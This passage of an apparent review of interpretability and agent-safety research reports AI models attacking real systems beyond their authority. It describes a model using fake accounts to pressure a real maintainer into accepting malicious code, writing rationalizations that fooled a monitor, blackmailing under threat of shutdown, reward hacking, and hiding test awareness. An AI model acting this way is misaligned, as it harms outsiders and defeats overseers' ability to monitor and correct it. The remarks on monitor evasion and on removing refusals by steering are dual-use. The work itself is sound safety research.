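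Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long record with a summary so that the run can continue. A summary shouldn't change the facts, so the jump suggests that the model's stated confidence depended heavily on how its history was worded.

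The model's answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

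The most informative experiments altered the record and measured what the model did next. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers inserted signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it went outside the intended environment in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

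Explicitly telling the model, in one line, that the host was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model never continued with its original method, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. These results are consistent with the model treating any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue. That would be worse than an honest mistake, but better than being willing to attack targets it has been explicitly told are real.

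Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. The researchers inserted a user message that limited the model to the systems named in its task. When this reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. That rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already been taking it. A simple response would be to have software repeat the limits before every risky action.

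The same kind of experiment gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged with the system (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer limits on its authority would therefore have done much more to stop Opus 4.7 than clearer evidence that the company was real.

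A third model, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It attacked a neighbouring system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off in only 5.5% of the runs, so the original stop was mostly luck. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed off every time.

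### What the activations added

These experiments left open a narrower question, whether Mythos 5's activations carried doubts it didn't write down when it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which the model described the environment as simulated. Uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control, although the model wrote no hedges in those sentences. The difference exists only on average, so no single position can be identified as a hidden doubt, and the T-lens can't show what the uncertainty was about.

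In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulated environment. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained a "this is real" signal, even though the nearby text neither used the word "real" nor questioned whether the environment was real. The absence of such text makes it less likely that the NLA was only paraphrasing the transcript.

The 19% figure doesn't settle what "real" meant. The model once wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real checkout page that had just loaded. "Real" might mean that the activation represented the open internet, or only that the page was working properly. If NLA descriptions used "real" at a similar rate during a run inside a genuine simulation, investigators could learn very little from the 19%. Anthropic reports no such comparison for this count.

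The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5, responding to follow-up questions, called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They sampled the NLA's descriptions five times for each answer, and counted a rationalization signal as stable if it appeared on at least 10 tokens in at least three samples. The signal was stable in 103 answers (4%). In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing".

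Anthropic offers a benign reading of these descriptions. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. An NLA that accurately summarised this text might therefore mention a justification for continuing without having detected a hidden motive. "Rationalization" implies that the model wanted to continue before it looked for reasons, and the activations at the time of the answer may not show which came first.

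Sampling five times also gives less protection than it seems to. If each sample wrongly showed the signal with probability *q*, and the errors were independent, an answer would qualify by chance with probability

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

This comes to 0.9% if *q* is 10%, and to 5.8% if *q* is 20%. An error rate of about 18% per sample would be enough to produce the observed 4%. Errors that come from the activations would recur in every sample, so the rule wouldn't remove them.

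A comparison group is a better safeguard, and Anthropic used one for the research model. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said no, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 contained a stable rationalization signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in the comparison group, the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

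This is the right kind of test, but the comparison group may have been small. All but 15 of the 225 answers ended with the model carrying on. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signals in it even if the true rate were the same in both groups. The tools did not find suspicious patterns everywhere, which counts in their favour. Apart from one passage in which the research model kept constructing reasons to continue, they gave no evidence that its reasoning during the run concealed doubts. That fits its behaviour, since it had investigated the question at length.

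Anthropic says the white-box results for Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about interpretability and reruns.

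The reruns deserve more weight than that ranking suggests. The written reasoning had led Anthropic to the wrong explanation in July. The reruns changed one thing at a time and measured what the model did, so they didn't depend on the model's honesty. They had weaknesses, including imperfect simulated replies and records that already contained the model's earlier misconduct, but they came closest to testing a cause.

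### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One, an offline monitor, uses a language model to review transcripts afterward. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated and therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

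Removing the reasoning would not always help. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm. The commands and results alone didn't raise an alert. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alert. This would roughly double the cost of the review but require no access to activations.

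The table gives the share of actions or turns that three kinds of monitor flagged in each incident.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with written reasoning | about 1% | about 50% | caught the incident; share not given |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

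The cyber classifiers did well on all three, and Anthropic refers to their "probe classifier scores", which suggests that they work at least partly from activations. But they detect hacking in general, and they triggered on the opening instructions alone, which described a legitimate exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the intended work. They could have ended these sessions, but they couldn't have shown that a model had moved from attacking a fictional company to attacking a real one.

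A monitor that used activations to detect biased reasoning could in principle fill that gap, but the NLA results don't yet support one. A monitor relying on a signal that appears in 4% of suspect answers would miss nearly all of them, and its rate of false alarms in ordinary work is unknown.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

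AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 had not received the false assurance given in Anthropic's tests. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, into approving the code. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

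Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that run for AISI with black-box methods. They took the summary the model would have received after a compaction, just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the replies so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

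After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. Preparing a harmful action counted as continuing, even if the model did not carry it out. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. These results make it unlikely that the model attacked simply because it lacked information.

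Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, cited a file that developers use to give instructions to an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such a file. Another argument was that the exercise must be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. Mistakes caused by weak reasoning should be more common in weaker models and should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. AISI concluded that this was probably "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's diagnosis was much the same, but AISI reached its conclusion without NLAs or the T-lens.

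Most of the investigation's evidence about why the agent attacked comes from the agent's written reasoning and answers to questions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either, a weakness that better interpretability could address. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

Evaluation awareness is a more immediate difficulty. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer Claude models look far safer, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models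 had improved or had become better at recognising tests. Astra's result is also unclear, because it usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, examines the GitHub run and the other eight transcripts in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The transcript plainly shows that the model deceived an outsider. It is harder to tell whether the model also misrepresented its own beliefs in its reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

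### Did any fix depend on the model's internals?

Anthropic made many of its changes before the interpretability results were ready. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, nine days before the assessment, and described inspection of the models' internal states as still in progress. By then the company had moved its riskier tests to more isolated systems and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. It had also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and confirm that each task could be solved.

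The new advice on prompts, which responds directly to what went wrong, is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas a false description gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees. The transcripts were enough to work this out without an NLA. The blocking classifier detects attempts to escape, so Anthropic could build it without knowing what the models believed, even if it reads activations.

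The evidence about training came from comparing models. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks, and Anthropic released it because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. The copy averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but adding these tasks seems to help, based on simulated tests graded by a language model.

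The interpretability results supported Anthropic's decision to withdraw its July explanation, since the company lists them among the methods behind its new view. But they contributed little, because the reruns had already shown that the attack did not depend on the model's stated belief, and AISI reached a similar diagnosis without interpretability tools. The incidents therefore don't meet the test of changing a safety decision in a way that less resource-intensive methods could not.

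The tools were meant to show whether the model sincerely misread the evidence or knowingly pretended to, but the answer mattered little for these particular fixes. Either kind of model would do less harm on a sealed network, and practice at accepting failure might help with both. The answer would matter more for deciding how far to trust a model afterwards. A model that knowingly pretends might learn to write more convincing reasoning for the monitor, so a developer who had ruled out pretense could rely more on monitoring. The signals from the NLA and the T-lens are too weak for Anthropic to rule it out.

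Existing methods could provide better evidence. Researchers could run the NLA on agents in actual simulations to measure how often its output wrongly describes the environment as real. They could also look for a direction that tracks whether the environment is real, then strengthen it while the agent works, without changing the text. The research model stopped every time its written reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real. If strengthening the direction also stopped an agent, that would be evidence that the unwritten signal affects behaviour. If the agent continued, investigators would have less reason to treat the signal as a suppressed belief that could have prevented the attack.

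## Changing behaviour by editing activations or training on them

Researchers can strengthen a direction in a model's activations to test whether an agent stops. Developers can make the same kind of edit every time the model runs, as a safeguard. They can also use internal signals during training, so that the finished model needs no correction. The alternative to both approaches is to tell the model what to do, which takes almost no effort.

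### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers usually find a steering direction in the same way as the simplest kind of probe, from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect:

*v* = (mean of *h* on the first set) − (mean of *h* on the second set)

In the toy network, suppose the activations average (4, 5) for urgent messages and (1, 5) for calm ones. Then the difference *v* is (3, 0). Dividing *v* by its length gives *v̂* = (1, 0), the "urgent tone" direction.

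To strengthen the concept, researchers add the vector to the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. To remove the concept altogether, they project it out:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v̂*)*v̂*

If *h* is (3, 4), then *h*·*v̂* is 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which scores zero for urgency.

The edit in this example also weakens a concept the network needed. The activation (3, 4) belonged to a token that carried only the "login credential" concept, at strength 5, and it seemed urgent only because the two directions overlap. After the edit, its credential score falls from 5 to 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, a loss of about a third. Overlaps are usually smaller in thousands of dimensions, but a strong edit can still disturb many concepts at once.

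*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a gentler edit, which caps the concept at a threshold τ:

*h*′ = *h* − max(0, *h*·*v̂* − τ)*v̂*

With τ = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (2, 4), and any activation scoring below 2 stays the same. A lower threshold has a stronger effect but alters more of the model's ordinary reasoning.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

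A probe may track information that the network never uses. Even when the network does use it, the best direction for detection can differ from the best one for steering. Suppose that cheating adds *s* × (1, 0) to an activation and text formatting adds *n* × (1, 1), where *n* varies from token to token, so the activation is (*s* + *n*, *n*). A probe with multipliers (1, −1) computes (*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*, which cancels out the formatting and measures cheating perfectly. But steering along (1, −1) changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with cheating, as much as the first. The difference in means between activations with and without cheating gives the better steering direction, (1, 0), if formatting is the same on average in both sets.

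Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured detection and steering side by side for 500 concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*c*), followed the user's instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

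| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer.

The same gap appears in agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that an agent's activations near the end of its reasoning clearly showed how settled its choice of action was. But adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the whole activation at the last 12 reasoning tokens with one from another run worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Changes to the written reasoning had strong effects, so by that point the decision may have depended largely on the text.

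Intervening earlier seems to work better, at least for simple choices. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a probe could predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool, and steering at that point changed the decision in some cases. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of steering directions across three models and found that the most effective directions came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that merely contained it. A developer who wants to stop attacks would therefore do better to collect activations from just before an agent attacks than from articles about hacking.

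### Using a feature's connections to predict its effect

Understanding a model's mechanisms could help most with choosing what to steer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features in an Anthropic model that both activate on the word "green" and look nearly identical by the usual descriptions. When the researchers asked the model what colour grass is, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

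The effective feature feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the other feeds into features for writing colour codes in software. The researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would matter for a question about colour codes, and suppressing it did change the model's answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

To find these connections, they measured how strongly each feature's output feeds later features, and gave more weight to pairs that are often active together. They then tested whether the connections helped Claude Opus 4.7 pick the effective feature from groups of three to five similar-looking features. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding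 the connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355.

That is a modest gain on ten groups of features, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. With so few candidates, researchers could steer each one and observe the effect. The method would save more work if there were thousands of candidates, or if each test required a long and expensive agent run.

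The researchers also applied it to a safety problem. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail, which it normally refuses to do. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail, while strengthening any of the others had no effect.

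This builds on earlier work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which found that representations of emotions affect how often Claude blackmails, flatters users and hacks rewards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strengthening the "desperate" representation increased reward hacking and strengthening the "calm" one reduced it. In some cases the model's reasoning still looked calm and methodical when the strengthened representation made it cheat, so a monitor that checked the text for signs of desperation would have missed the cause.

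Understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour may also help researchers find a direction that keeps working in new settings. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), an agent's standing instructions create a strong tendency to call tools, and requests for analysis activate features that counteract it. The direction behind this tendency kept working with new tasks and interfaces, unlike the one in the web-agent study, although its strength had to be adjusted for some tests.

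### Steering compared with prompting

In the AxBench comparison, prompting beat every method that edits activations, and stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. But the test favoured prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions. The task was to work a topic into a response, which doesn't conflict with anything else models are trained to do. Safety problems often arise when a model doesn't follow an instruction it was given. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often stopped following a reminder of its limits within a few turns.

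Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed some of the poor SAE results on bad labels. They relabelled features using human-tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On some topics, SAE steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, but it still did worse than prompting. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

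Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and barely changes others, while ordinary steering changes all of them. They trained a small model to choose the steering strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. This method did better than other steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench.

An even simpler change is to steer for less time. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) edited only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the few after it, in four models on five tasks. Later tokens still draw on the edited activation, and the first words of the response influence the rest. For example, a model that is made to begin with "Sorry" tends to continue with a refusal. These short edits often kept much of the control of longer steering while harming general ability less.

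Prompting still worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a final answer in a box. Steering gave more control than prompting over refusing harmful requests and over leaving out the box, which the models seemed to add by default. This suggests that steering is most useful when an instruction conflicts with what a model tends to do. That might apply to an agent with a strong tendency to finish its task, but none of these five tasks involved an agent acting in an environment.

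### Steering command-line agents

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested steering on agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) a total of 194 tasks, about half of them malicious, in isolated test environments. Before each command, a probe reads the activation at one middle layer and estimates whether the next step will be harmful. If the probe predicts harm, the system steers the model before it writes the command.

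The steering method is crude. It adds the same number, α, to the ten entries of the activation that matter most to the probe. The researchers chose the sign of α by trying both. For each flagged step, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tries about eight values of α, reads the resulting commands, and picks the one with the best combination of safety (weighted 60%) and usefulness (40%).

The table shows how often the agents carried out a harmful step, and how often their output became repetitive or broke off. The reminder is a prompt telling the model to act responsibly, and RepE is an earlier steering method.

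| Protection | Llama: harmful | Qwen: harmful | Gemma: harmful | Average collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 2.2% |
| Reminder | 47.6% | 82.6% | 64.3% | 3.7% |
| RepE | 42.9% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 7.3% |
| Agent MechSuits | 16.7% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Random direction, same search | 40.0% | 30.4% | not tested | 9.0% (two models) |

On average, harmful steps fell from 86% to 13%. These percentages are based on only about 42 steps for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Some of the improvement may also come from collapse, because garbled output usually does nothing, and the judge counted a step as safe if it did nothing dangerous.

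In the comparison that used a random direction, DeepSeek still searched for the best strength, and this alone cut Qwen's rate of harmful steps from 91% to 30%. Much of the gain therefore comes from disturbing the model and letting a capable reviewer choose among the results. The probe's choice of entries adds to the gain, but unreliably. Llama's rate of harmful steps was 17% with 10 entries, but about 60% with 5 or 15.

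There is better evidence that the chosen entries affect behaviour. Reversing the steering at 16 steps where Llama had firmly refused made it act harmfully at all 16. The same change overturned 63% of Gemma's 27 refusals. Anyone with a model's weights could use this method to remove its refusals.

As a detector, the probe classified 97% of steps correctly on average, beating every language model and guardrail the researchers tried. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it had learned the researchers' rule from its training examples. That rule counts a step as harmful only if it directly carries out an attack, but the language models were prompted to flag any potential risk.

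If the probe is this accurate, software could block the flagged command without risking collapse. Steering is better than blocking only if the agent can then do something useful, and a malicious task leaves it nothing useful to do. Steering makes more sense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads during a legitimate task. It cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen from 86.7% to 6.7% with no collapses. But the probe did not reliably detect the attacks, so the researchers had to switch the steering on by hand.

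The full system also made the agents somewhat worse at ordinary work. With protection, the models completed an average of 93% of the harmless tasks they had completed without it. Luo and colleagues recommend combining the method with sandboxing, limits on permissions and checks on commands.

### Training on what a probe detects

Steering must be applied every time the model runs, whereas training can make the change permanent. A probe can supply the reward for that training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach at Goodfire to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims with web searches, and the researchers fitted probes to predict its verdicts. During training, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct each claim that the probes flagged. A frozen copy of the original model then read Gemma's response, and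 a probe on the copy's activations scored the response. The reward combined this score with ratings for clarity and relevance.

The general worry is that training a model on a signal can make the signal less informative. Here, the student can't raise its score by altering its own activations, because the probe reads only the frozen copy's activations during training, so the student has to write different text. After training, the probes also judged corrections about as well from the student's activations as from the frozen copy's. The student could still learn to write text that misleads the probe reading the frozen copy, and Prasad and colleagues, who trained for only 360 steps, acknowledge that more training might change the result.

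False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer of them. Another 35 points came from later claims being more accurate after corrections were inserted into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, reports that inserting corrections reduced false claims by about 25% even without the new training. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running probes alongside the finished model.

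When choosing among 256 possible corrections for each error, the probes picked one that worked nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did by judging the text itself. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts, so a fairer test would also train a text-reading judge on them. The savings are clearer, since rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Performance on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

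Using this method to prevent attacks would require reliable labels for the behaviour within long runs. The signals of rationalization in Mythos 5 were too weak to use as a reward. Anthropic's training on impossible tasks, which rewards a model for accepting failure, does not require a probe.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are another way to bring steering into training. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can extract a persona vector from a plain description of the trait. The process generates responses that show the trait and responses that avoid it, then takes the difference between their mean activations. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or to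 suppress it while the model runs.

Researchers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, a method called preventative steering. The aim is to keep the model from learning the trait that the vector adds. As a simplified example, suppose fitting the training data requires a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the level by 4. If steering raises it instead, the weights don't need to change in that respect, and the model returns to 1 when the steering stops. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the edit as *h* + α*v* at every token during training, with nothing added once the model is in use.

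*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that preventative steering works only partly. Fine-tuning three small models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised that trait to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, hallucination stayed at 70% or more in every model, while sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama but only to 76% in the largest Qwen model.

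The method also unintentionally changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks on one safety test from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals in the first place, so the steering may have undone that damage rather than made the model safer overall. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

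Adding a prompt during training can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. The added sentence almost entirely prevented the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data, and the models still learned the narrow task. Developers who want to use persona vectors for this purpose should first show that they work better than this kind of prompt.

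### From one answer to a long run

Most of this evidence concerns single answers or single steps. Even Agent MechSuits, which is designed for long runs, measured its safety gains only on the first harmful step of each malicious task, in isolation. Only the harmless tasks ran from start to finish with the protection on. Error rates that look tolerable for one step can accumulate over a run. If an agent reaches five dangerous steps and steering has an independent 13% chance of failing at each, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Halting the agent at the first alert avoids this accumulation.

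A steering strength chosen in chat may also be wrong for an agent. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models towards or away from refusal, both in chat and as agents with simulated tools. To reach half the maximum effect, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Gemma 3 12B needed 38% less. The range of strengths that work can also be narrow. In one test of OLMo 2 7B as an agent, steering had almost its full effect at strength 30 and none at 43, by which point the output had become incoherent.

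Researchers have started to derive steering directions from whole runs. *REVEAL* (2026), for instance, uses the outcomes of runs to select the moments from which it builds its directions. Safety researchers still need to let steered agents finish malicious or compromised tasks and compare the harm they cause with the harm caused by agents that the same detector halts. Until steering is shown to cause less harm than halting, or to allow more legitimate work at the same level of harm, the evidence supports it as a way to influence individual decisions but not to control an agent over a long run.

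## Finding hidden problems before release

Steering that is too unreliable to control a deployed agent can still help testers before release, because the altered model only has to behave sensibly during a test. Anthropic used steering this way in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested.

### What an audit has to establish

One convincing transcript is enough to show that a model will delete evidence. Clearing a model is harder because examiners have to support a claim about everything it might do after release, most of which they'll never see.

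Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks that claim into parts. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment limited to particular situations would probably do little harm. Only one of the four arguments against unnoticed, widespread misalignment rests on the assessment of the finished model. The others rest on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, and the way the company trained these particular models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

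Clean test results are weak evidence against rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 tests, that chance is above 5% for any *p* below about 3%, so examiners can't confidently exclude a rate of 2% even if every test is clean. To exclude a rate of one in 100,000 by the same standard, they would need about 300,000 clean tests.

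Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such problems. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents found six runs in which a model attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500 transcripts. But when Anthropic later simulated the essential features of Claude Mythos 5's situation, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The behaviour was common in a situation that examiners had not thought to create.

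All of this arithmetic assumes that the model acts the same way in a test as it does in use.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios where the model can misbehave, apparently unobserved. In one, company emails show that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's misconduct, and that a maintenance window will let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in over 80% of its responses, it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

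Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with the model, describes how researchers tested whether the recognition explained the good behaviour. They chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. For one, they subtracted the model's activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered against each direction at every token and repeated the tests.

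Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the honeypots, but for most the rate was 1–5% or zero. The effect varied widely between sets of tests.

| Test set | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
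| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the compliance scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and never mentioned a test. When one of the prompt-pair directions was suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. Recognizing the test may therefore have influenced the unsteered model even though it didn't mention it. If so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed that influence.

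The researchers also looked for signs that these features matter without steering. Four of the SAE features had become more active on misalignment tests during training. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, their activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance, even among responses that didn't mention a test. The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering and in some conditions misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model had improved in other ways too.

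Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe the result more strongly. They say the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that steering revealed that Sonnet 4.5 "did in fact" misbehave roughly 8% of the time. They also note that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although researchers had put great effort into them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

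### What the steering cannot rule out

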